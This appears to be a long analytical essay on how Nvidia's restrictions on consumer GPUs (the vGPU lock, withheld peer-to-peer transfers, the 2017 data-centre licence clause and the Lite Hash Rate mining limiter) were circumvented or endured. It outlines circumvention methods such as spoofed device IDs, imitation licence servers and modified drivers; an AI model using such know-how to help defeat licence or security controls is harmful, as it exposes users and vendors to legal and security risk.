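Before 2021, Nvidia's GeForce driver for Windows would not start if it detected a virtual machine. Owners who wanted to give a virtual machine direct access to the card, known as passthrough, hid the signs of virtualisation from the driver. Nvidia lifted the restriction in spring 2021, as AleksandarK reported in *NVIDIA Enables GPU Passthrough for Virtual Machines on Consumer-Grade GeForce GPUs*. GeForce owners could then give the whole card to one virtual machine with Nvidia's approval, but they still could not split it among several.

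By January 2021, a hobbyist had found a way to enable vGPU on unsupported cards. Open-IOV's *VGPU Unlock* names Jonathan Johansson as the project's creator. In the earliest published description, *vgpu_unlock* (2021), Johansson pointed out that some GeForce and Quadro cards share a physical chip with supported Tesla cards, so their lack of vGPU was "only a software limitation".

The host driver checked a card's identification number to determine whether it could use vGPU, according to release notes quoted in Lilly's *How To Unlock NVIDIA Virtualization On GeForce GPUs*. Johansson's tool gave the driver the number of a supported card with a similar chip. Because the tool didn't alter the card, this method was safer than the old soldering and easier for others to repeat. The press covered it that April, a few weeks after reports of a bypass for Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining.

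The tool worked only on Linux servers that used KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Virtualization Unlocked On Gaming GPUs via Hack* judged it useless to most people because it did not support Windows or VMware's hypervisor, which many companies used. The tool also did not remove the licence check, so a virtual machine on an unlocked GeForce still slowed down after 20 minutes unless it obtained a licence.

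By the measures of durability, this was a partial defeat of the lock. It came almost five years after the GTX 1080, a Pascal card, went on sale in May 2016, and about two and a half years after the September 2018 release of the RTX 2080, a Turing card. These long intervals probably reflect low demand more than the strength of the lock. Few gamers wanted to split a card between virtual machines, and the project began with one person and a fairly simple idea.

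Nvidia's regular driver releases did little to slow the project. Other programmers produced faster and more up-to-date versions of the tool. *NVIDIA vGPU with the GRID 15.0 driver* describes a patch for that release that was working two days after Nvidia published it.

### Why it stopped at Turing

The tool eventually covered most cards from four generations of Nvidia GPUs. The later guide *NVIDIA vGPU on Proxmox* begins its list of usable cards with the second wave of Maxwell products, which Nvidia launched in 2014. Pascal followed in 2016 and Turing in 2018. A description of one version of *vgpu_unlock* also includes Volta, a 2017 generation with very few consumer cards, but marks it as untested.

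The early reports are less clear about Ampere, the 2020 generation. In 2021, Tom's Hardware and Lilly both listed the GA102, the chip in the RTX 3090, as supported. But the writer who patched the 15.0 driver excluded every Ampere card that Nvidia did not officially support, along with the whole 2022 Ada generation. The early listing was probably hopeful or untested, since nobody seems to have documented regular use of the tool with a GeForce Ampere card.

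The usual explanation is that Nvidia moved part of the function from the driver to the card. On earlier generations, the host driver divided up the GPU. On Ampere and later cards, vGPU relies on a standard called SR-IOV, which lets one physical device appear to the computer as many smaller ones. The hypervisor assigns these to virtual machines. The card itself has to present the smaller devices, and GeForce cards do not. A false identification number can get the driver to start vGPU, but it cannot make the card present devices that its firmware or fuses have switched off.

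Some evidence supports this explanation. The A40, which shares its die design with the RTX 3090, officially supports vGPU. If the driver's check had been the only obstacle, passing off the RTX 3090 as an A40 should have worked, as the same trick did on Turing. Proxmox, the company behind a widely used hypervisor, tested an RTX A5000, a professional Ampere card that supports vGPU, and found that it ships with vGPU turned off. This suggests that, on Ampere, a setting on the card matters as well as the driver's list.

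New circuits in Ampere are a less likely cause of the change. Nvidia lists a known issue in which VMware's hypervisor shows a Tesla T4 as 32 separate GPUs. The T4 is a Turing card, so that generation could apparently already present itself as many devices, although Nvidia's vGPU software didn't yet depend on this ability.

The presence of the GPU System Processor, which is another proposed explanation, cannot be what stopped the tool. This small processor on the GPU runs signed firmware and has taken over some of the driver's work. According to Nvidia's driver documentation, it also dates to Turing, and the tool worked on Turing cards. Nvidia may, however, have given the processor a larger role later.

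The general explanation seems right, but public documents don't show whether a fuse or signed firmware keeps SR-IOV off on a GeForce card. If it is firmware, the limit may not last, because a flaw in the firmware could let owners turn SR-IOV on.

The RTX 3090 went on sale in September 2020, four months before Johansson's vgpu_unlock project appeared, so Nvidia did not switch to SR-IOV in response to it. SR-IOV also had ordinary engineering advantages, such as better separation between virtual machines. But it gave Nvidia a much stronger lock than the one it replaced. The vgpu_unlock community kept its patches working on older cards for years without a well-documented success on the newer ones.

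### Imitation licence servers

The licence check also has a weakness, because Nvidia lets customers run the licence server themselves. The guest driver must accept a licence from a machine that the customer owns and that might never connect to the internet. Hobbyists have published programs that imitate this server and grant licences nobody has bought.

A vendor can make imitation harder by having the driver require cryptographic proof that a server is genuine. Nvidia's more recent drivers reportedly check this more strictly, and simple imitations no longer work with them. Hobbyists responded by altering the driver's check too, which they could do because the guest driver is also software on their own machine. Most of what is publicly known comes from the hobbyists. Nvidia does not appear to have discussed these programs publicly or sued anyone over them.

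A licence server of this kind can protect a product only as well as the code that checks its responses. The proposals for AI chips would put that code in signed firmware instead of a driver, so the vGPU record is weak evidence of how hard they would be to bypass.

### Who used these tools

Almost all the public evidence points to use by hobbyists. The *vGPU_Unlock Wiki*, which Shah wrote with other volunteers in 2021, offers the tool "with no warranty or support whatsoever" and directs readers to a chat server for help. It also says the project lets people avoid the costs of Nvidia's technology. Lilly expected most GeForce owners to have no use for the tool.

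Commercial use was possible in principle. Tom's Hardware suggested that someone with hundreds or thousands of gaming cards could rent out remote desktops, but doubted that the service would be any good. Subramaniam (2021), in *Hack allows unlocking GPU virtualization functionality on consumer NVIDIA cards*, was also unsure how well it would work. There seems to be no public case of a large company relying on vgpu_unlock or an imitation licence server. Small hosting firms in particular may still have used them unnoticed.

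For most businesses, the savings from using unofficial software would not justify the risk. A firm with 500 office desktops would pay about $25,000 a year for licences at list price. With unofficial software, it would need someone to repair the system after each driver update, without help from Nvidia, and a failed repair could leave 500 people unable to work. Proxmox warned in early 2025 that even users with valid licences might not qualify for enterprise support, because Nvidia did not officially support Proxmox's hypervisor.

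Audits add to this pressure. Enterprise software agreements commonly let the vendor inspect a customer's records, and the vendor can easily compare a company's purchase orders with its number of users. A disgruntled employee can also report the company. An individual with one old card at home has no purchase records worth inspecting and no support contract to lose.

This probably explains why Nvidia could tolerate weak technical checks. The people able to defeat them mostly weren't going to buy a data-centre card, so each bypass cost Nvidia little revenue. Customers with large budgets had reasons to comply however weak the driver lock was. Those reasons disappear if the vendor is not allowed to deal with the customer. A company that US export rules bar from buying Nvidia's best chips has no Nvidia support to lose by breaking a licence, and it is unlikely to let Nvidia's auditors in.

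### Direct transfers between gaming cards

Nvidia also withheld direct transfers between GPUs, known as peer-to-peer, from the RTX 4090. These transfers let one card write straight into another card's memory. Without them, data has to pass through the computer's main memory, which slows down AI work split across several cards. Nvidia's Pascal gaming cards could make direct transfers through ordinary expansion slots, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Confirms GeForce Cards Lack P2P Support*. The $1,599 RTX 4090 could not, although the $6,800 RTX 6000 Ada, which used the same die design, could. At first, Nvidia's driver wrongly reported that the RTX 4090 supported peer-to-peer, and programs that tried to use it crashed or corrupted their data. An Nvidia employee eventually confirmed in a thread on the company's forum, *Standard nVidia CUDA tests fail with dual RTX 4090 Linux box*, that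 the card did not support it and promised that future drivers would report this correctly. The employee gave no reason, but Tom's Hardware inferred that Nvidia wanted to protect sales of its professional cards.

In May 2022 Nvidia published the source code of its Linux kernel modules, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system. Tiny Corp, which was preparing to sell AI computers built from consumer graphics cards (T0@st, *Tiny Corp. Prepping Separate AMD & NVIDIA GPU-based AI Compute Systems*), used that code to release a modified driver in April 2024. The driver restored direct transfers on the RTX 4090, 18 months after the card went on sale. The card's signed firmware did not prevent the change, because the restriction was in code on the host computer and the card could still carry out the transfers. One participant in the forum thread soon switched to the modified driver.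 The benefit varied greatly with the workload. *Patching NVIDIA's driver and vLLM to enable P2P on consumer GPUs* (McLeod, 2026) reported 15 to 50% more throughput from a language model on two RTX 3090s, after changes to both the driver and the program that ran the model. *Dual RTX 5090 TP=2* found an average gain of only 2.7% on two RTX 5090s. Nvidia did not restore direct transfers on the RTX 5090, and in 2026 the card's owners were still using modified drivers to get them.

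## The 2017 ban on GeForce cards in data centres

At the end of November 2017, Nvidia forbade the use of its gaming cards in data centres through a clause in the GeForce driver licence. Under the clause, the driver "is not licensed for datacenter deployment". The one exception was blockchain processing, which in practice mostly meant mining cryptocurrency. The clause also covered Titan cards. Nvidia did not change the cards or add a lock to the driver, so the driver ran as well in a data centre as anywhere else.

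Nvidia put the restriction on the driver because, under its GeForce licence, it sells the hardware outright and licenses only the software. A buyer can therefore put a GeForce card in any building, but the card does little without a driver. The main alternative to Nvidia's driver in 2017 was Nouveau, a Linux driver written by volunteers. Nouveau could not run CUDA programs, and it could not run recent cards at normal clock speed because that required signed firmware that Nvidia had not released for the purpose. A company that wanted to do serious computing on a GeForce card therefore needed Nvidia's driver and had to accept Nvidia's terms.

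### When the clause took effect

Most of the press noticed the clause about a month late. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Forbids GeForce Driver Deployment in Data Centers* (2017) reported it on 26 December. The article included a machine translation of a notice that Sakura Internet, a large Japanese hosting company, sent its customers on 21 December. Sakura dated the change to 30 November. The Register's *Nvidia*, published in early January 2018, instead placed it "in the past few days", because Google's saved copy of the licence from 31 December did not contain the clause.

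The Register's date cannot be right, since Sakura had cited the clause by its article number ten days before the date on Google's saved copy of the page. Nvidia's website probably showed different licences at nearly identical addresses. In *Nvidia's change of licensing terms*, a thread on a machine-translation forum, one user found the clause only after he added a setting for GeForce to the page's address. The addresses that Sakura gave its customers, which TechPowerUp also printed, contain a similar setting. Google may have saved the page from an address without that setting. Sakura's date of 30 November is the best available, because Nvidia had written to the company about the clause.

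### Why data centres bought gaming cards

Until the mid-2010s, slow FP64 arithmetic kept many professional buyers away from GeForce cards. Machine learning does not need FP64, so the cards attracted new customers with large budgets. bit-tech's *Nvidia clamps down on GeForce use in data centres* (2018) argues that Nvidia could not respond with another performance limit, because any limit that hurt the new workloads would also have hurt consumers. Games and neural networks both relied on fast single-precision arithmetic.

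The Register put the price of the GeForce GTX 1080 Ti at $699 and that of the Tesla V100, then Nvidia's newest data-centre card, at over $9,000. For the price of one V100, a buyer could have bought twelve GTX 1080 Tis, which together offered about 136 TFLOPS in single precision, compared with about 14 for the V100.

This comparison makes the gaming cards look better than they were. The V100 had tensor cores, which could reach about 112 TFLOPS in half precision (16-bit numbers) on suitable work. Twelve gaming cards also needed several servers and drew about 3,000 watts at full load, compared with 250 for the V100. The GTX 1080 Ti's strength was cheap single precision, which suited anyone training many small models or running separate jobs on separate cards. TechRadar's *Here’s where Nvidia doesn’t want you to run its GeForce GPUs* attributes the gaming cards' appeal to half precision, but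 the GTX 1080 Ti was even slower at half-precision arithmetic than at FP64.

Universities had the same incentive. A technician at an academic medical research facility told The Register that much of its data did not need the double precision of Tesla cards. He expected the clause to affect research institutes that relied on cheaper GPUs and objected that it exposed researchers to legal threats.

### What Sakura Internet did

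Sakura rented out dedicated servers with four TITAN X cards each. According to Sakura's notice, Nvidia wrote that downloading the GeForce driver to these servers infringed its right, as copyright holder, to control copying. The machine translation is unclear in places, but Nvidia apparently wanted Sakura to stop providing the servers to customers who had downloaded the driver on or after 7 December.

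Three weeks after the licence changed, Sakura suspended new orders for both of its TITAN X models but kept selling servers with Tesla V100, P100 and P40 cards. Sakura did not concede the legal point, and told customers it was still discussing Nvidia's claim with experts. It described the suspension as a temporary precaution to avoid inconveniencing customers.

The suspended TITAN X servers offered about four times the value for money of Sakura's best Tesla option for single-precision work, according to a reader who commented on TechPowerUp's article and cited Sakura's published specifications. There is no sign that Sakura brought them back. Sakura Internet's *高火力シリーズ 仕様一覧* (2025), a price list for the same line of servers, includes V100 cards.

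Nvidia achieved this with a letter. The TITAN X cards were already in Sakura's racks and working, and any driver downloaded before the change still ran. But Sakura also sold servers with three models of Tesla card, so it depended on Nvidia for the rest of its GPU business. It is unclear whether the copyright claim or that dependence mattered more.

### Nvidia's defence

Nvidia gave engineering reasons for the clause. It told CNBC, in a statement that Data Center Dynamics quoted, that it had never designed GeForce and Titan cards for data centres, where machines run around the clock in tall racks and need more complex cooling. It told The Register that its Tesla cards came with technical support, a guaranteed supply of parts and a three-year warranty for data-centre work.

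The reliability problem affected at least some users. One commenter on Slashdot's *Nvidia Wants To Prohibit Consumer GPU Use In Datacenters* described spending a great deal of time on faults in machines full of gaming cards, including some that froze after eight hours of constant use. But Nvidia could have dealt with this by refusing warranty claims from data centres, and the technician who spoke to The Register thought most institutions would have accepted that.

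The blockchain exception makes the engineering explanation much harder to believe. Mining companies ran GeForce cards at full load day and night, often in hot and crowded warehouses, so a rule meant to protect cards from harsh conditions would have covered them first. Morris (2018), in *Nvidia Bars Use of its Consumer Video Cards in Data Centers*, suggests that Nvidia saw mining as a bubble and was happy to take the short-term sales. Price also explains the exception, since miners would not have paid $9,000 for a Tesla card and banning them would have lost GeForce sales without gaining Tesla sales. The ban did apply to AI companies, which might well have bought Tesla cards instead.

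An Nvidia spokesperson said the company did not intend to prohibit non-commercial or research uses below "data center scale", and would discuss other unlicensed uses with customers case by case. These assurances do not appear in the licence, so Nvidia remained free to withdraw them.

### Would the clause hold up in court?

There seems to be no public lawsuit, court ruling or regulator's opinion on the clause, so its legal strength is uncertain. Users raised three objections to it within days of the first reports.

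The licence does not define "datacenter". When The Register asked for a definition, an Nvidia spokesperson acknowledged that there are many types of data centre, but said they were typically larger deployments, often in racks of several servers, that gave many users access to always-on GPUs. *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban*, a post on the forum of Lambda, a company that sells GPU servers, similarly treated a small rack in an office as outside the clause and a warehouse full of servers as almost certainly inside it.

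Many customers fell somewhere in between. In *New NVIDIA EULA prohibits GTX/Titan cards in datacenters*, a discussion started by Phantom107 (2017), users of Octane, a 3D rendering program, worried about their own networks of gaming cards. A member of Octane's staff cited a definition from an internet standard to reassure them that only cloud providers counted. That reading is too narrow, because the standard describes a complex of servers, network equipment and storage that provides applications, computing or storage, and mentions cloud infrastructure as one example. A film studio's machine room could also fit the definition.

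Courts often interpret an unclear term in a standard contract against the company that wrote it. This rule would help a laboratory with two racks, but not a company like Sakura, which runs a data centre by any definition. The GeForce licence also forbids customers to "provide commercial hosting services" with the driver. Nvidia could use that term against a hosting company without proving that the company runs a data centre.

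A company that bought GeForce cards in the summer of 2017 could reasonably object to learning that December that it could not use them in its data centre. Nvidia said the new terms would not apply to customers who did not download new drivers, according to a CNBC report relayed by Slashdot. Lambda's post also treated drivers released before 30 November as unaffected.

Old drivers kept their original terms, which answers most of the legal objection but gives customers only temporary relief. Nvidia did not need to apply the new terms to those drivers, because customers would have to replace them anyway. Drivers need security fixes, newer versions of CUDA require newer drivers, and a driver from 2017 cannot run a card from a later generation. Anyone who wanted the RTX 2080, released in September 2018, had to use a driver that came with the data centre clause.

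In *Impression Products v. Lexmark*, a 2017 case about printer cartridges, the US Supreme Court held that a company's patent rights in an item end when it sells that item, though the company can still enforce a contract with the buyer. Nvidia avoided this limit on patent rights by relying on copyright in the driver, which it had not sold.

That argument is complicated by *MDY v. Blizzard*, a 2010 case about software that played a video game automatically, in which a US appeals court ruled that breaking a licence term is not always copyright infringement. The forbidden act must involve one of the rights that copyright protects, such as copying. Running a GPU in a particular building does not obviously do so. Downloading a driver makes a copy, which may be why Nvidia concentrated on downloads in its letter to Sakura. A court might accept that Nvidia had never permitted copies for data centres.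 It might instead treat the clause as an ordinary promise about where to use the software, in which case Nvidia would have to sue for breach of contract and prove its losses.

Sakura's case was further complicated because the company was in Japan, while Delaware law governs the licence. Customers who rent a dedicated server also often install their own software, so Sakura's customers may have downloaded the driver and accepted its terms themselves. If so, Nvidia would have needed a separate reason to hold Sakura responsible.

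The licence helps to explain why nobody has tested these points publicly. It requires private arbitration in California for most disputes and bars class actions, though either side can still ask a court to protect its intellectual property. The February 2025 version limits Nvidia's liability to five dollars. The licence also ends automatically if the user joins a legal proceeding against Nvidia over the software, so a hosting company that challenged the clause would risk losing its right to use the driver as soon as it filed its claim. Some disputes may have ended in private settlements.

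### The clause in 2026

The clause was still in force in 2026. The February 2025 licence, which Nvidia had on its website in June 2026, allows GeForce and Titan software only on cards the user owns, and not in data centres. It has no blockchain exception. Nvidia had little reason to keep one, because Ethereum, the main cryptocurrency mined on GPUs, had abandoned mining in 2022. Nvidia also still had the older licence, which includes the exception, online in July 2026, and it is not clear which licence applies to a particular download.

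Under the newer licence, customers agree to cooperate with Nvidia and to supply information it reasonably requests to verify compliance. Nvidia also keeps its rights under the licence even if it fails to enforce them, so a hosting company cannot safely assume that years of tolerance amount to permission.

In 2022 Nvidia published its Linux kernel modules under open-source licences, which do not restrict where people can use the code. The newer driver licence also allows users to modify any part that Nvidia supplies as source code. Tiny Corp relied on this openness to restore direct transfers between RTX 4090s. But the CUDA libraries that sit above the kernel modules and the firmware on the card remain closed, and an AI program written for CUDA needs both. A company could use the open modules in a data centre without breaking their licence, but it would breach Nvidia's terms if it installed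 the rest of the GeForce driver there.

Nouveau can now use Nvidia's signed firmware to run newer cards at normal speed, though it still does not support CUDA. An owner whose programs don't need CUDA could therefore avoid the clause by using Nouveau. Few AI companies have done this, because so much of their software depends on CUDA.

### Who complied

The largest cloud companies rent out Nvidia's data-centre cards rather than GeForce cards, but this is weak evidence that the clause worked, because many had chosen those cards before it existed. Data Center Dynamics reported that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent announced plans to deploy the Tesla V100 in 2017, months before Nvidia changed the licence. Like large vGPU customers, they also had a relationship with Nvidia to protect.

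An anonymous Slashdot commenter claimed that Nvidia had already been stopping companies from selling ready-made GeForce clusters for a couple of years, so customers had to buy the servers and cards separately and assemble the clusters themselves. If this is true, Nvidia was using its control over supply to restrict system builders before it used the licence.

Smaller hosting companies have openly ignored the clause. In *GeForce Software Licence*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, the founder of a cloud start-up asked how LeaderGPU and iRender could rent out GeForce cards if the licence forbade it. The founder added that LeaderGPU was a member of Inception, Nvidia's programme for start-ups. A reply on Nvidia's behalf confirmed that the company allowed GeForce cards in data centres only for blockchain work, but did not address the two companies.

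Companies still rent out GeForce cards in data centres. Cloudzy's *GPU VPS ホスティング*, a hosting company's sales page, advertised RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 servers in April 2026 alongside the A100, a data-centre chip. Vast.ai, an American marketplace where owners rent out their own machines, and AutoDL, a Chinese rental service, have also listed GeForce cards for years. Some of these providers may have private permission from Nvidia, and some marketplace machines are in people's homes, but these exceptions are unlikely to account for all of the listings.

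These companies advertise, so Nvidia could find them as easily as customers can. It has apparently not acted against them, probably for commercial reasons. As with vgpu_unlock, many of the users would probably not have paid for a data-centre card, and a student who learns CUDA on a cheap card may become a better-paying customer later. Suing small hosts would also risk a ruling against the clause, which currently deters large companies at almost no cost to Nvidia.

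The clause failed early among small hosts, but established ones have complied with it since 2017, as far as outsiders can tell.

### Size, power and cooling

Changes in the design of GeForce cards may have kept more of them out of data centres than the licence did. The GTX 1080 Ti and the TITAN X suited servers fairly well. Nvidia's own versions each took up two expansion slots, drew 250 watts and blew their hot air out of the back of the machine. Nvidia's version of the RTX 4090, released in 2022, takes up three slots and draws 450 watts. Its fans also push some of the hot air back into the case, where neighbouring cards take it in. A server with room for eight two-slot cards holds at most five of these.

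The L40, a data-centre card with the same die design as the RTX 4090, takes up two slots and draws 300 watts. It has no fans of its own and relies on the server's. Eight L40s need 2,400 watts, while eight RTX 4090s would need 3,600. Powerful gaming cards ordinarily use large coolers to stay quiet, so the RTX 4090's size does not prove that Nvidia wanted to keep it out of servers.

These obstacles make it more expensive to run GeForce cards in data centres but do not prevent it. Operators can mount the cards in open frames, as cryptocurrency miners did, or fit water cooling. Workshops in China rebuild RTX 4090s as two-slot cards for servers, sometimes with more memory. For a host with cheap space and labour, the savings on the cards can easily exceed the cost of this work.

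The physical obstacles and the licence affect different operators. Sakura's TITAN X cards fitted its servers, but the company stopped taking orders for them after a letter from Nvidia. A Chinese operator that buys its cards through resellers and has no contract with Nvidia can disregard such a letter, but must still fit a three-slot, 450-watt card into a rack.

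## The cryptocurrency mining limiter

When Nvidia banned GeForce cards from data centres in 2017, it exempted cryptocurrency mining. By early 2021 miners were buying so many GeForce cards that gamers could hardly find one, and on 18 February Nvidia responded by announcing that its next gaming card, the RTX 3060, would mine Ethereum at about half speed. It soon extended the limit to most of its range under the name Lite Hash Rate (LHR). Unlike the limits on FP64 and vGPU, which withheld a general capability from everyone, LHR slowed only one kind of program. The people who worked to bypass it were also more motivated than the hobbyists behind vgpu_unlock, because every improvement earned them money.

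### What Ethereum mining asked of a GPU

Ethereum's users keep a shared record of payments without a bank. Until September 2022, miners competed to add each new batch of payments to that record. A miner's GPU combined the batch with a guessed number and put the two through a hash function, which turns any input into an unpredictable number of fixed length. If the result fell below a target, the miner won new coins; otherwise, the GPU guessed again. Miners had no better method than guessing, so a miner's expected income was proportional to its hash rate, the number of guesses it made per second. A good gaming card made tens of millions of guesses per second, or tens of megahashes per second (MH/s).

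Ethereum's designers wanted to keep specialised mining chips from taking over, so they made each guess depend on memory. For every guess, the GPU had to read 8,192 bytes, in 64 pieces of 128 bytes each, from unpredictable places in a table that took up just over 4 GB in February 2021. The RTX 3060's memory can deliver 360 GB a second, enough for about 44 million guesses a second, and faster arithmetic would hardly have raised that number. Games also need fast memory, so gaming cards were very good at mining.

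### Recognising a miner

According to Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, the RTX 3060's driver would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's algorithm and cut the hash rate by around 50%. Nvidia did not publish the attributes. The pattern of memory reads is a likely candidate, since few other programs spend nearly all their time on short, random reads from a table of several gigabytes. TechPowerUp described the limiter as lowering the card's clock speeds once it detected mining.

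Detecting mining is harder than limiting a card's speed across the board. A reader commenting on an AnandTech article about the announcement argued that Intel can easily stop owners from running a processor too fast, because the chip can measure its own speed, but that identifying a program's purpose is much harder. A detector that is too sensitive slows down scientific programs that resemble mining, and one that is too lenient lets miners through. The reader expected Nvidia's approach to work, but only because few GeForce owners ran other heavy computing programs.

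Nvidia said nobody would be able to remove the limiter. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* quotes Nvidia spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo describing a "secure handshake between the driver, the RTX 3060 silicon, and the BIOS (firmware)". The handshake checked the signatures of both the firmware and the driver, so an owner could not simply delete the detector from either. XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked via beta driver* reports that Nvidia also said going back to an earlier driver would not restore full speed.

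In their AnandTech article *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, Smith and Cutress (2021) were sceptical of the limiter. They warned that miners needed only one driver without the limit to unlock every RTX 3060. They also explained that Nvidia had not limited cards already on the market because miners could keep using the existing drivers, which allowed full-speed mining.

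### Mining-only cards

On the same day, Nvidia announced the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP), a separate product for miners. These cards had no display outputs, so they were useless for games. Nvidia rated the four models at 26 to 86 MH/s.

CMP cards looked like poor value beside unrestricted gaming cards. The fastest one, the 90HX, drew 320 watts for its 86 MH/s. Smith and Cutress compared it with the RTX 3080, a gaming card that reached 98 MH/s on 224 watts, and estimated that the 90HX would make financial sense only at around $600. The comparison slightly favours the RTX 3080, because its power figure probably comes from a card tuned for mining, while the 90HX figure is its rated power. But gaming cards also had better resale value, because miners could sell them to gamers when mining stopped paying, while a used CMP card would be worth very little.

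Nvidia benefited from selling miners separate CMP cards. After the previous mining boom, miners sold their used gaming cards cheaply, which hurt Nvidia's sales of new ones. Used CMP cards could not compete with new GeForce cards in this way, and Nvidia could set their price without changing what gamers paid. Nvidia reported about $550 million in CMP revenue for the year to January 2022, compared with about $12.5 billion from gaming products. Only $24 million of the CMP revenue came in the last quarter, so most miners still buying cards by then apparently preferred other cards.

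### Driver 470.05

The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February 2021 at a list price of $329. Eighteen days later, journalists confirmed that one of Nvidia's drivers removed the limit.

Nvidia had given driver 470.05 to software developers and testers of early Windows versions. The German site HardwareLuxx tried it with several combinations of card and firmware, and bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021) relayed the results. With the limiter active, the best previous result for an RTX 3060 was 21.7 MH/s. A modified combination of driver and firmware raised this to 35 MH/s. Driver 470.05 with unmodified firmware reached over 41 MH/s, close to the most the card's memory allows.

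Nvidia admitted that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it, but other websites already had copies. The signature checks did not block the driver because Nvidia had signed it. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, pointed out that the driver also had no expiry date, so Windows miners could use it indefinitely. Nvidia presumably needed an unrestricted driver for its own engineers. But any validly signed driver of that kind would bypass the limiter for anyone who had a copy, and Nvidia had no way to revoke it on cards it had already sold.

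The driver only partly defeated the limiter. It did not run on Linux, which most large miners used, and in a computer with several RTX 3060s it removed the limit only from the primary card. Other checks, such as one on the width of the card's connection to the computer, still worked, though miners soon found cheap ways to satisfy some of them. bit-tech wondered whether Nvidia had meant to let people with a single card mine, but Nvidia's embarrassed statement makes that unlikely.

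### The second version

Nvidia responded by changing the cards it had not yet sold. On 29 April 2021 it released driver 466.27, which was newer than 470.05 despite its lower number. According to Nvidia's release notes, quoted in Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*, RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May required the new driver. Owners of those cards therefore could not use the leaked one. Wccftech reported that the new limited cards used newly numbered chips, which may be how Nvidia kept the older driver from running them. Anyone who had bought an RTX 3060 before mid-May could continue mining with 470.05.

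In late May Nvidia began shipping limited versions of the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti, which it had originally sold without a limit. Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the new versions would carry an LHR label on the box, and that the change would not affect cards people had already bought. Nvidia never limited the RTX 3090, its most expensive gaming card at the time.

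The second version of the limiter was fully effective for less than three months. On 15 August 2021, the developers of the mining program NBMiner released an update that raised limited cards from 50% of their normal mining speed to between 68% and 70%, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021). Tom's Hardware's *RTX 3060 Ti LHR Receives a 35% Hashrate Boost in NBMiner* reports that one user's RTX 3060 Ti went from 30 to 40.5 MH/s.

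NBMiner left the limiter in place. Its developers kept their method private, but a steady 70% of unrestricted mining speed suggests that they changed how the program mined so that the limiter responded less often or less strongly. Ethereum's rules fixed the calculation, and changing them would have required agreement across the whole network. But a program could vary the timing and order of the work.

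T-Rex, a rival program, went further by mining two currencies at once. It used about 70% of the card's capacity for Ethereum and the rest for a currency that the limiter did not recognise.

Competition between these programs led their developers to keep attacking the limiter. Mining software usually kept a small share of its users' output as a fee, often about 1%, so its developers earned more when users' cards ran faster, and miners could switch programs in minutes. Criminals also exploited the demand with a supposed tool for unlocking LHR cards that was actually malware.

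### The Lapsus$ theft

In late February 2022 a group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and claimed to have taken a terabyte of data, including source code for drivers and firmware. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), a US government report, describes Lapsus$ as a loose group based mainly in Britain and Brazil, with eight to ten known members, some of them teenagers.

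The extortion group Lapsus$ threatened to publish a large folder of hardware files unless Nvidia released new firmware that removed LHR from every RTX 30-series card. The security company Sophos reproduced the message, in which the group said it had "decided to help mining and gaming community". On 1 March, Lapsus$ also demanded that Nvidia make its drivers open source, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Hackers who stole data from Nvidia demand the chipmaker remove cryptomining limitations* (2022). Nvidia refused to remove the limiter, and the group leaked the credentials of more than 71,000 employees, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia hackers leak employee credentials*.

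Lapsus$ also claimed to be selling a complete bypass for the second version of LHR, but there is no sign that it had a working one. The Board found no evidence that any of the group's victims paid, and the FBI knew of no sales of stolen data, as BeInCrypto noted in its summary of the report. British police arrested several suspects that March.

The theft also exposed two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign Windows drivers. Both had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with expired certificates so that old hardware would keep working. Criminals soon used the certificates to make malicious software look like Nvidia's. The Board describes attackers using this technique to switch off security software, but does not name the company whose certificates they had stolen.

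Windows used these certificates to verify that a driver came from Nvidia. They did not unlock any graphics cards, because a card checks its firmware against different keys, and there is no public evidence that Lapsus$ obtained those. Anyone with the firmware keys could have signed firmware without the limiter. The group still got far enough into Nvidia's network to take source code and signing material, so a firmware limit depends as much on the vendor's internal security as on the chip's design.

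### Full speed in May 2022

NiceHash, a Slovenian company that runs a marketplace for mining power, released a version of its QuickMiner program on 7 May 2022 that it said restored 100% of Ethereum mining speed. The release worked on Windows and covered every limited card except the RTX 3050 and the 12 GB RTX 3080, which had a third version of the limiter. It came just over two months after the Lapsus$ theft, but no public evidence connects the two.

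Independent tests supported the claim for the RTX 3080 Ti. The Polish site Benchmark.pl measured 117 MH/s, up from a range of 85–88, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* reports 108–110 MH/s, up from 77. The card's memory delivers up to 912 GB a second at its standard speed, enough for about 111 MH/s, so both results are near that limit. Benchmark.pl's higher figure suggests its testers had overclocked the memory, which miners routinely did.

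In both tests, the speed before the unlock was already more than 70% of the speed after it, rather than half, which suggests that both sites were comparing NiceHash's release with existing workarounds. For a miner already using one of those workarounds, the full unlock increased speed by roughly 35 to 40%. PC Gamer noted that a couple of people with a different card, the limited RTX 3060, reported no improvement.

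The third version took slightly longer to defeat. Tom's Hardware found that a 12 GB RTX 3080 reached only about 65 MH/s with the new program, less than 60% of what its memory allows. On 19 May NiceHash released an update that reached 90% on both remaining cards, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022). A reader of Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* pointed out that NBMiner had done the same more than a week earlier.

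| Version | Cards | On sale from | First partial defeat | Full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
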